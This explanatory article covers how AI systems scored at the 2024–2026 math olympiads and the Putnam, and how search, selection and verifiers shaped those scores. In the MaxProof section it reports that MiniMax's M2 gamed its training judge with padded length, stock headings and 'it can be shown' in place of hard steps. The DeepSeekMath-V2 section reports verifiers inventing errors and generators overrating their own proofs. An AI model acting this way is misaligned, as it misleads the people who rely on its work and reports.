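f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that the sum f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single such function as r ranges over the rational numbers. The answer is 2.

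Chen gives a short human proof. We write x → y when the first equation holds. The second equation is the first with x and y exchanged, so the condition is that x → y or y → x for every pair. In particular, x → x for every x, so f(x + f(x)) = f(x) + x.

The first step is to show that f never takes the same value twice. Suppose f(a) = f(b), and label the numbers so that a → b. Then f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Also, a → a gives f(a + f(a)) = f(a) + a. The left-hand sides are equal because f(a) = f(b), so a = b.

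Next, suppose s → r, and let D = f(r) + f(−r). Apply the condition to the pair s + f(r) and −r. Since s → r, the value of f at s + f(r) is f(s) + r, and the two possible equations simplify to

f(s + D) = f(s), or f(f(s)) = s + D.

In the first case, D must be 0 because f never repeats a value. In the second, D = f(f(s)) − s, which doesn't depend on r.

Suppose two numbers a and b both give nonzero sums, labeled so that a → b. Since a → a is also true, the previous step applies with s = a to both of them, and both sums equal f(f(a)) − a. So there is only one possible nonzero value, and counting 0, there are at most two possible values.

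A full solution also needs a function for which the sum takes two values. Chen uses f(x) = ⌊2x⌋ − x, where ⌊2x⌋ is 2x rounded down to a whole number. The sum is 0 for r = 0 and −1 for r = 1/3. This function meets the condition because the first equation holds when the fractional part of 2x is at least that of 2y, and the second holds otherwise.

AlphaProof's proof is very different from Chen's. It applies the defining condition repeatedly, splits into cases at each "or", and works through a very long list of cases without first establishing general facts about f. A contestant would probably run out of time or lose track, but neither is much of a problem for a program connected to Lean. The proof is as valid as the short one, but far less useful to a mathematician who wants to know why the answer is 2.

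Gowers was impressed nonetheless. DeepMind's announcement quotes him as saying that the program's ability to find a "non-obvious construction" was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". He also told the New York Times that a useful research tool couldn't be very far away. Buzzard was more sceptical, arguing on the forum that a short, well-defined list of techniques is enough for IMO problems, while research is "a very different kettle of fish". Gowers's prediction now looks more accurate, since DeepMind's later AlphaProof Nexus applies Lean-checked search to open research problems.

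### Where the answers came from

Problems 1, 2 and 6 ask for an answer as well as a proof, and the Lean theorems that DeepMind published contain the answers. For example, the theorem for Problem 1 states that the numbers with a certain property are exactly the even integers. Some people therefore suspected that humans had given AlphaProof the answers along with the translated problems, which would have made its task easier than the contestants'.

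Wieser confirmed that the team had not given AlphaProof the answers. The statement it received had a blank where the answer should go, and the team took precautions to keep it from filling the blank with something that changed the meaning of the equation. AlphaProof filled in the answers that appear in the published theorems.

Gemini proposed the candidate answers, on the order of 100 per problem according to Hubert's talk. Many were easy to eliminate with a counterexample. For example, Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is divisible by n for every positive integer n. The answer "all integers" would fail because α = 1 and n = 2 give a sum of 3, which is not divisible by 2. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the remaining candidates.

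A supplied answer would have helped much more on some problems than on others. The answer to Problem 2 is the single pair (1, 1), which is the first thing anyone would try, and the answer to Problem 6 is 2. Almost all the difficulty in both lies in the proofs. The answer to the snail problem is 3, but people tend to expect a much larger number, so the answer would have been a useful hint.

### Human data and verified search

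People supplied the practice problems, the text that Gemini learned from, the translations of the contest problems, and the Lean library of definitions and theorems that every proof relies on, while the system found the proofs. DeepMind's announcement describes no experiment that removes one of these ingredients and tests the rest, so the proofs themselves are the best evidence of how much each ingredient mattered.

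These proofs are very strange to read. Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, pointed out that the proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. Induction is a method for proving a statement about every whole number, so there is no reason to use it on just one. The proof then gives its entire main argument in what should have been the preliminary case. Elsewhere there are symbols that have no effect. Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, took the style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs.

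That inference is reasonable for the individual steps but weaker for the ideas. The training rewarded only correct proofs, so it did not penalize pointless steps, wherever the useful ones came from. Another participant compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which would play aimless moves once it was winning because a narrow win counted as much as a large one.

The central idea of Problem 2 was also familiar. The problem asks for which positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. The trick is to consider ab + 1. If n could be −1, the two expressions would be (ab + 1)/a and (ab + 1)/b, which have ab + 1 in common, and a standard theorem gives large positive values of n that behave like −1 for this purpose. According to Chen, nobody at the time seemed to know a solution that avoided this idea, and the same technique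 solves a problem from the 2005 IMO. AlphaProof used it too. It could have learned the idea from human mathematics, but ab + 1 is so short that a search might easily have found it.

AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can find proofs without imitating human ones. AlphaGeometry 2 is even clearer evidence, because its language model was trained from scratch on machine-generated data. But neither system's results show that it can exceed the best human work. Their combined score was lower than those of 58 teenage contestants, and people had chosen the range of problems they learned from.

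### Formal systems in 2025 and 2026

Later formal provers again used ordinary mathematical language in the search. At the 2025 IMO, Aristotle, built by the start-up Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems, enough for gold. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a proof-search model combined with tree search and an informal reasoning pipeline. The informal part drafts an argument in prose and breaks it into smaller claims, which the formal part tries to prove in Lean.

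This division of labour addresses a weakness that AlphaProof's case-by-case solution to Problem 6 suggests. A prose draft can supply general facts that make a proof short, such as that f never repeats a value. Several short searches also usually take much less computation than one long one. A false claim in the draft only wastes time. But using these drafts makes it harder to separate human knowledge from search, because they come from a model trained on human prose.

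Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved four problems at the same contest in three days of search, scoring a silver-level 30 points, and solved a fifth with more time afterwards. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, was trained to use tools such as Lean while working. Ju and colleagues report in their survey that it solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a very difficult exam for North American undergraduates. They also report that AxiomProver, by the start-up Axiom Math, and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

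AxiomProver reportedly went on to earn full marks at the 2026 IMO. Its Putnam results give a better idea of how much searching such a score can involve, because Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the time and tokens it used for each problem. These are the figures for the first three problems.

| Problem | Time | Tokens | Finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 minutes | 7 million | 652 lines |
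| A2 | 185 minutes | 6 million | 556 lines |
| A3 | 165 minutes | 8 million | 1,333 lines |

That is 6,000 to 11,000 tokens per line of the finished proof. A line of Lean is rarely more than a few dozen tokens, so nearly all the computation went into work that doesn't appear in the result, such as reasoning and failed attempts. The figures don't show how much was reasoning and how much was failed attempts, which would help in judging what the underlying model could do in one attempt.

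Enforcing the exam's deadline would have lowered AxiomProver's score. Axiom (2026) reports that an official proctor gave the team each half of the Putnam after that half had begun, and that AxiomProver solved eight problems by the end of the exam day and the other four over the following days. Even the count of eight is lenient, because AxiomProver took 185 minutes to solve A2, five minutes longer than the three-hour session students had for that half of the exam.

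## Competition results from systems that prove in ordinary language, 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 IMO, Google and OpenAI each ran a language model that read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in prose instead of a formal language. The companies kept to the contestants' limit of four and a half hours for three problems. Both models scored 35 out of 42, the gold cutoff, with complete solutions to Problems 1 to 5 and no points on Problem 6. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. Neither company has said how many attempts its system made.

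### What Google disclosed

Google's entry was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons at length before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that, for the contest, Google gave the model extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and instructions that included general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The model also used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before giving a final answer.

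Parallel thinking differs from best-of-n, in which the attempts don't share results. If one line of reasoning proves a fact that another needs, combining them can solve a problem that no line would have solved alone, and the coverage formula no longer applies. A later National University of Singapore (NUS) profile of Thang Luong, which describes lines of reasoning that interact and refine one another, fits this reading. But Luong and Lockhart don't say how many lines the system used, how it combined them or how much computing it needed.

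The curated solutions are also hard to assess. Contestants can't bring books into the room, though they do arrive knowing hundreds of solutions. The collection can't have contained the 2025 problems, but it could have given the model a useful technique at the right moment. Google published no score for the same model without the collection, the hints or the parallel thinking.

Outsiders couldn't easily measure these effects. The Deep Think that Google released to subscribers on 1 August 2025 was a faster variation of the contest model, according to a Google employee's correction quoted in Willison (2025). Only a group of mathematicians received the full version.

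### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's core team, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, spent about two months on the final stage of the project. They described the work in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Earlier reinforcement learning had relied mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Wei had a technique for tasks that are hard to verify, such as multi-page proofs, and the team says nothing in it is specific to the IMO. They haven't explained how the technique determines which proofs to reward.

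The second factor was inference-time compute. Hsu told Scientific American that the team extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, and that the gains were surprisingly large. Brown said in the Sequoia interview that the result "also involved scaling up parallel compute" and had a "multi-agent component", but that the team probably couldn't go into much detail.

That is the closest either company comes to describing how it sampled proofs. "Multi-agent" could mean that several copies of the model worked independently and a judge picked one proof. It could equally mean that some copies wrote proofs while others criticised them, or that all of them shared partial results. If the copies worked independently, the model must have been able to write each submitted proof in one attempt, however rarely, but this doesn't follow if they exchanged results.

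Hsu said that the team used a lot of compute on Problem 6 and that the model finally returned "no answer". Wei regards this as progress because earlier models tended to produce a convincing but wrong proof instead. To withhold its failed drafts, the system must have had some way of recognising them as failures, and the same ability would let it choose a good proof from among many bad ones. But one refusal is little evidence of how often the system accepts a false proof or rejects a correct one.

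Wei followed the model's partial progress during the run and checked the proofs by hand before the graders received them. Wei says this was out of curiosity. There is no sign that anyone on the team chose between proofs, but an outside observer would have been better placed to confirm that.

### Who graded the proofs

OpenAI hired former IMO medallists to grade its proofs. Three of them read each proof, and all three had to agree. Google's proofs were graded by IMO coordinators, who also grade the students. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records this difference. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said that graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. According to a note at the end of Google's announcement, the IMO's review did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model.

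Evan Chen, who graded Problem 3 at the 2025 IMO, explains the normal grading procedure in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, posted under the name vEnhance (2025). The coordinators first try the problem themselves and draw up a marking scheme. They and the team leaders then read the students' scripts separately and meet to agree on each mark. The scheme for Problem 3 was so strict that Chen several times had to call over the problem captain to confirm it to a leader.

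These mark schemes are confidential, so OpenAI's graders could not have used them. In late June, about two weeks before the contest, Joseph Myers said in a forum discussion with Kevin Buzzard that a proper comparison with human scores needed the same mark schemes, and that developers should already have been talking to the organisers (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). The IMO had emailed OpenAI about a formal contest in Lean, which the company declined. Brown says that nobody offered a natural-language option, in a statement quoted in Simon Willison's blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

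Luong objected to OpenAI's claim in a post quoted in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025), writing that "no medal claim can be made" without the official guideline, and that losing one point would turn gold into silver. A score of 34 would indeed have missed the gold cutoff. But OpenAI's graders deducted no points, and a marking scheme matters most for incomplete solutions, where graders must decide how much partial credit to give. Both companies published their proofs. In the discussion below *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader who went through the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's solution to Problem 4 went in circles for a long time.

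The coordinator who wrote that post was sceptical of official grading too. At the closing party, representatives of AI companies, which the post doesn't name, walked around with laptops asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. This had little in common with the usual process, in which coordinators consult one another to keep their marks consistent. The coordinator also complained that no formal rules governed AI participation, and pointed out that a student who scores zero on a problem has that zero published.

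I would put little weight on the grading dispute when it comes to whether the ten proofs are right.

Anyone with the training can read the proofs and look for gaps, but neither set of graders examined the process that produced them.

### How the format changes the meaning of a score

Shortly after the contest, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, illustrated the problem by imagining different rules for a human team. The team leader might give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks and software. All six students might work together, with the leader steering them away from dead ends. The leader might submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Tao argued that a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under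 some of these, even though the students would still have done the mathematics.

Tao concluded that scores are hard to compare unless someone other than the competitors controls the test conditions. He declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods were not disclosed in advance. He did not aim this argument at any particular company. Applying it to the two 2025 systems gives mixed results.

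| Change to the format | Gemini Deep Think | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4.5 hours per session | No, but total computing undisclosed | No, but total computing undisclosed |
| Rewritten problems | No | No |
| Tools or internet | No | No |
| Several solvers at once | Yes, number undisclosed | Yes, number undisclosed |
| Hints or reference material | General hints and curated solutions | None disclosed |
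| Choice of the best of several proofs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The time limit restricts AI models less than it seems to. Tao's thought experiment included a machine that lets students live through months while four and a half hours pass outside, and parallel computing comes close to that. A thousand copies of a model running for one session would do 4,500 hours of work in total, or about half a year's worth.

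Defenders of the results can reply, as Epoch AI stresses, that each system submitted one answer per problem. This rules out the crudest kind of selection, in which a company submits many proofs and counts the one that the graders like, but a system could still select among many attempts before submitting. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 20% on each of five problems. With one attempt at each, it solves all five about once in 3,000 contests. With 32 attempts at each and a perfect selector, it solves all five more than 99% of the time, while still submitting only one answer to each. Without selection, a model would need a pass rate of about 87% on each problem to have an even chance of solving all five.

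A better reply to Tao is that generous rules help only those who are already fairly good. Most teenagers would still score zero with a week per problem and five classmates to help. So even under the least favorable assumptions about selection, both models must have been able to produce most of the ideas in these proofs.

### How hard the 2025 problems were

The ideas weren't especially deep, though. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the contest had been a poor test of new abilities because of an unlucky set of problems. Chen rated the first five problems 25 or below and the sixth 50. Since 2000, only one other contest had as many problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. Solving the first five and failing the sixth therefore shows only that a system's limit is somewhere between medium and brutal difficulty, a very wide range.

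AI systems had already solved problems in that range. In May 2025, Deep Think solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Even some publicly available models could solve Problem 3, the hardest of the five. So the 2025 scores couldn't show whether models writing in prose had caught up with AlphaProof, let alone passed it.

Chen, who had to solve Problem 3 before grading it, was surprised by how easy it was. Writing as vEnhance, Chen recalls starting at about five in the morning and having a full solution on paper by six, when a typical Problem 3 or 6 can take more than a whole session. The problem is about functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers with the property that, for every a and b,

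f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^(f(a)).

The task is to find the smallest number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. The answer is 4. Epoch AI's outline of Chen's solution has five steps, most of which come from substituting something simple for a or b.

Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides a^a − f(a)^(f(a)). Since f(a) also divides f(a)^(f(a)), it divides a^a, so every prime factor of f(a) is a factor of a. In particular, if p is prime, f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.

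Second, suppose that f(p) is greater than 1 for some odd prime p, and let a = p. By Fermat's little theorem, x^p and x leave the same remainder on division by p, so f(b) and b do too, for every b. Now take any prime q that doesn't leave remainder 1 on division by p. Then f(q) doesn't either, so f(q) isn't 1, and the same argument with q in place of p shows that q divides f(b) − b. There are infinitely many such primes q, so f(b) − b must be 0. Therefore f(n) = n for every n, which is well within the bound.

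In the remaining case, f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. Suppose an odd prime p divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = p then shows that p divides p^n − 1, which is impossible because p^n − 1 is one less than a multiple of p. So f(n) is always a power of 2.

The fourth step gives the bound. For odd n, the first step shows that f(n) = 1. For even n, setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1. By a standard result, the largest power of 2 dividing 3^n − 1 is four times the largest power of 2 dividing n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.

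The last step is to give a function that reaches the bound, such as f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n. Some students gave a construction that was right except for f(2) = 8, which is impossible because the first step shows that f(2) must divide 4. Chen wishes the official marking scheme had covered this mistake.

Both companies' proofs follow this path with minor variations. It requires competence with remainders and trying the obvious substitutions, all techniques that appear in the training data of a model trained on thousands of olympiad solutions.

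Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The minimum is 2,112. The natural arrangement, which leaves the diagonal uncovered and lays a strip on either side of it in each row, takes 4,048. Finding the best arrangement is hard, and a solver must also prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. Epoch AI knew of no language model that got the right number. Willison reports that six contestants received full marks on the problem and another 55 received partial credit.

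Epoch AI saw an advance in reliability, since each system submitted five prose proofs without a logical gap. But this reliability belongs to the whole system, and a mediocre prover with an excellent selector would look as dependable from outside as an excellent prover.

### Full marks in 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company also known as RedNote, used dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 student contestants also got full marks. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and they had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the submissions.

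AFP's report doesn't list Google or OpenAI among the official 2026 entrants, so there is no direct comparison with their 2025 systems. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported on LinkedIn that each scored 42 points. This was a private test, so it deserves less weight than an official mark.

The 2026 problems were a better test than those of 2025. The gold cutoff fell from 35 to 29. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives the median human mark on each problem:

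| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median mark out of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

In 2026, at least half the contestants scored zero on Problem 3, and at least half scored zero on Problem 6. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), models below the frontier failed to solve Problem 3 in all eighteen runs, while Claude Fable 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, completed the whole contest. A perfect score in 2026 therefore required solving problems that still separated strong systems from weaker ones, whereas scoring 35 points in 2025 did not.

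The companies disclosed less about their methods than one would like. According to van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, Xiaohongshu says it built an internal scaffold around a branch of dots-note-3.0. The scaffold generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family, which wrongly suggests that a fairly small model achieved a flawless score unaided.

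The model Xiaohongshu released in August was not that branch and came without the scaffold. The company had promised a full technical report within a week, but the model's download page, dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, still listed the report as "coming soon". It isn't clear how many proofs the scaffold generated per problem or what the tools were. As quoted by AFP, Huawei praises Celia's "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" but gives no method.

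### Inferring ability from an undisclosed run

A correct proof of a new problem is good evidence about the system that produced it, however the system found the proof. That may be enough for anyone who only wants correct proofs.

It's much harder to infer the model's ability from the system's score, because a weak model with a superb verifier can score as well as a strong model with a crude one. Suppose a system submits a randomly chosen proof from those its verifier accepts. Each submission needs an 87% chance of being correct for the system to have an even chance of getting all five problems right. If half of the model's attempts are correct, the verifier has to be only about 7 times as likely to accept a correct proof as an incorrect one. If 1% are correct, it has to be about 670 times as likely.

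This is why it matters which tools Xiaohongshu used. If they included a mechanical proof checker, almost no wrong proofs would have been accepted, and the model could have earned full marks with enough attempts even if very few of them were correct. If the tools were only a calculator and a scratchpad, the model itself must have done much more of the work of finding and checking proofs.

Even if a company made only one attempt at each problem, solving five would show less about its model's reliability than people tend to assume. A model with a 55% chance of solving each of five problems solves all five about 5% of the time, so five successes can't rule out a pass rate that low with much confidence. OpenAI's own staff were unsure what to expect. Brown was willing to bet on gold two months before the contest, but a colleague thought the odds were at least two to one against it.

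To tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the search, readers need to know the number of attempts, the share that were correct, the rule for choosing among them and the total computing used. NVIDIA released the code, the submitted proofs and an account of the computing for its officially graded 2026 entry, which scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry.

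## Comparisons of the same model with and without selection

Researchers outside Google and OpenAI couldn't examine the components of the companies' contest systems, but they could run public models on the same problems and vary the scaffold, the program that organises generating, checking, revising and selecting solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 2025 IMO problems depended heavily on the scaffold. It averaged 13 points out of 42 with one scaffold and produced complete solutions to five problems, worth 35 points, with another.

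### A knockout among 32 attempts

The lower score comes from MathArena, the project by Balunovic and colleagues that tests models on new competitions. They gave the IMO problems to six models, all released before the contest except OpenAI's GPT-5.

For each problem, a model wrote 32 attempts and then ran a knockout tournament between them, keeping the one it judged better from each pair until only one was left. Two people independently graded the winning proof without knowing which model had written it. The team ran this procedure four times, so each model made 128 attempts at each problem but submitted only four.

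| Model | Average score out of 42 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | $15 |

GPT-5 scored 16 points (38%), short of the 19 needed for bronze. Its four runs cost about $214 in total, or roughly $9 for each submitted proof. Spending more didn't reliably raise scores. Grok 4 cost the most but came second to last, and many of its attempts gave an answer with hardly any explanation.

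These scores already include a good deal of selection. One of the human judges looked briefly at some of the raw attempts and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the knockout. That is only one person's impression of a sample, but if it is roughly right, selection more than tripled Gemini's score. Epoch AI estimates that selection increased the computing required by one to two orders of magnitude. The judge also noticed that some of the rejected proofs were more coherent than the winning ones but contained more factual errors, so the models weren't choosing on style alone.

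A knockout can still eliminate correct proofs. With 32 entries, the winner has to survive five comparisons. If exactly one attempt is correct and the model prefers it to an incorrect one 80% of the time, the correct proof wins the tournament about 33% of the time, compared with 3% when choosing at random. At 95% per comparison, it wins 77% of the time. The graders marked only the winners, so nobody knows how many correct proofs the models wrote but eliminated.

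### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, took three of the same models and had them correct their proofs as well as judge them. One model plays every role, with different prompts, and has no access to web search, code or other tools. The procedure has six steps:

1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt ranks rigour above reaching an answer and tells the model to present a partial result if it can't find a full proof.
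2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. Acting as verifier, the model checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the reasoning is incomplete.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes any complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the proof using the report, and the program goes back to step 3.
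6. The program accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution. The procedure solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. The second step asked the model to continue, which gave it more tokens to reason with, so part of the improvement probably came from thinking longer about one attempt rather than from choosing among several.

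The five passes in the last step guard against false accepts. If a verifier misses a certain flaw 30% of the time, and its checks are independent, the flaw survives five checks about once in 400 tries. But Huang and Yang ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated outputs more alike, so a flaw that got past the verifier once was more likely to get past it again. They report from long use that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often it did.

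### Testing the criticisms

Huang and Yang's prompts, graders and amount of computing all differed from MathArena's, so the rise in GPT-5's score doesn't show the effect of their pipeline alone, although they write that it "isolates the contribution of our pipeline". They don't report how many times they ran the procedure or what it cost. The MathArena baseline also selects from more than one attempt, so the comparison is between two kinds of selection, one of which includes revision.

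The reported baselines for Grok 4 also differ. Huang and Yang give 21.4%, whereas the 5 points that Balunovic and colleagues list come to 12%. The gain is large from either baseline.

Another criticism is that Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints in the first version of the work, telling it to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and still got solutions to both problems, though using more computation. They conclude that the hints had improved efficiency without adding a new capability.

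That is fair, but efficiency is a large part of capability when success depends on repeated attempts. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 1%, it cuts the expected number of attempts from 1,000 to 100. The hint for Problem 1 also pointed fairly directly to a solution, since Evan Chen's short solution is an induction that deletes one line at a time. However, olympiad problems have only a handful of standard methods, and a program could try each in turn.

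The solutions were already public when Huang and Yang did this work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 predate the contest, so they can't have learned the solutions in training, but GPT-5 might have. Huang and Yang argue that contamination would also have raised GPT-5's baseline. However, a partly memorized solution could help over many rounds of correction even if it were useless in a first draft. This possibility matters little because the two older models solved the same five problems.

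The researchers' own knowledge matters more, because a team that can recognise a correct proof may be tempted to keep restarting the system until one appears. The score would then measure coverage rather than the system's own ability to choose a correct proof. Under the stated rule, the verifier decides which proofs to accept, but readers can't tell whether the procedure succeeds on most runs or one in fifty without a count of restarts and wrongly accepted proofs. Epoch AI pointed out in August 2025 that the result was neither preregistered nor independently verified. The proofs are easier to assess, because Huang and Yang published them in full.

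The best answer to these criticisms comes from a different contest, where Huang and Yang could not have tailored the prompts to the problems or decided when to stop. After they released their code, the MathArena team ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of MathArena, explains that the team's own experts graded the ten problems. Gemini scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd among 434 human contestants.

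This test confirms that the pipeline helps a lot, though on problems that suited the model better than the IMO's did. Gemini alone scored much higher on the IMC than it did on the IMO, where its answers were chosen from 32 attempts. So the result doesn't establish how often the pipeline would solve five IMO problems.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the verifier

Huang and Yang prompted ordinary models to check proofs, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, the verifier, to do it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 competition problems that required proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written solutions as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). In training, the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

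This left a loophole, because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a mark of 0 while reporting an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors in a verifier's report exist and justify the mark. When they added its judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before.

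They then trained the proof generator to assess its own work. When they had simply asked a generator to write a proof and evaluate it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. The new reward was

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-assessment).

The self-assessment scores well only if it agrees with the verifier's mark and describes real problems. A model can earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it marks the proof 0, but it earns nothing if it marks the proof 1. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1.

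To test revision, Shao and colleagues started 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist and let the model revise each attempt up to seven times. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more revisions, and the proof that the model itself rated highest was much better than the average one. Both revision and selection helped, but the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, which the generator had learned to satisfy.

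For the hardest problems, the team used a much larger search, starting with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each. In every round, the program takes the 64 best proofs, selects eight reports from the checks of each, and has the model write a new proof from each pair of proof and report. This produces 512 new proofs per round, or more than 8,000 per problem if the search runs for all 16 rounds. The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Even a verifier that missed a flaw 90% of the time would miss it in all 64 independent checks only about 0.1% of the time.

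Human experts graded the top-rated proofs from this search and found that it had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. Shao and colleagues give no single-attempt score on that contest, so it is unknown how much the search contributed. The same design, used with a newer DeepSeek model, later scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam under the official jury. *Beyond Benchmarks* says this score would have placed it among the top three human participants. NVIDIA's 2026 entry, described by Moshkov and colleagues, also follows this design.

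### MaxProof, round by round

Unlike the other teams, the Chinese company MiniMax published the best score in the pool after every round of the search. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses a single general-purpose model, M3, to write, check, repair and compare proofs.

Its design was a response to a failure with the previous model, M2, which MiniMax had trained to write proofs that satisfied a single automated judge. M2 learned to score well by writing longer answers, using standard headings and replacing the hard steps with phrases such as "it can be shown". According to *MaxProof*, MiniMax's blog post on the same work, the share of proofs that scored well with the training judge but badly with an independent one rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. A verifier's usefulness therefore depends on which model wrote the proofs, and training a model against a verifier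 can cause the verifier to accept flawed proofs more often.

The independent judge wasn't reliable either. The paper gives the example of Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO, which asks whether certain moves can turn six boxes with one coin each into five empty boxes and one with exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins. The answer is yes. M2 answered correctly but merely asserted the difficult part of the proof, and the training judge awarded full marks. The second judge gave it 0.05 out of 1, but partly because it thought the answer was "no". Its argument assumes that 2⁵ leaves a remainder of −1 on division by 2011, when the remainder is 32. Chen and colleagues repeat this mistake in their own discussion. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to catch this kind of fault, where a judge supports a low mark with an invented error.

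MaxProof tries to limit false accepts by scoring each proof by its lowest mark. M3 writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times. In each of up to ten rounds, the program picks four promising but imperfect proofs and has M3 revise each in two ways. In a "patch", M3 fixes the reported errors and keeps the rest, and in a "rewrite", it looks for a different approach. The search stops early only when two proofs have full marks, because one might be a false accept. A search that runs all ten rounds produces 112 proofs per problem. When the search ends, M3 chooses among the top four proofs in a knockout tournament.

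Adding up the scores for the six problems in each contest gives the following totals out of 42.

| Contest | One attempt per problem | Best of the first 32 | Best after revision | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

The two contests had opposite results. On the IMO, revision added 11 points. Patches filled in a vague induction on Problem 1, completed an argument on Problem 3 and fixed one lemma on Problem 5. Problem 4 reached full marks only near the end of the search, after a rewrite that used a different approach.

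On the USAMO, the US national olympiad, the best proofs among the first 32 attempts totalled 36 points. Revision improved the best proof of Problem 2 from 2 points to 6, but the final knockout chose a proof worth 2. The submitted score was therefore no higher than perfect selection from the first 32 attempts would have achieved. Chen and colleagues write that sampling 32 attempts would add far less than ten points, but their round-by-round table shows a gain of exactly ten.

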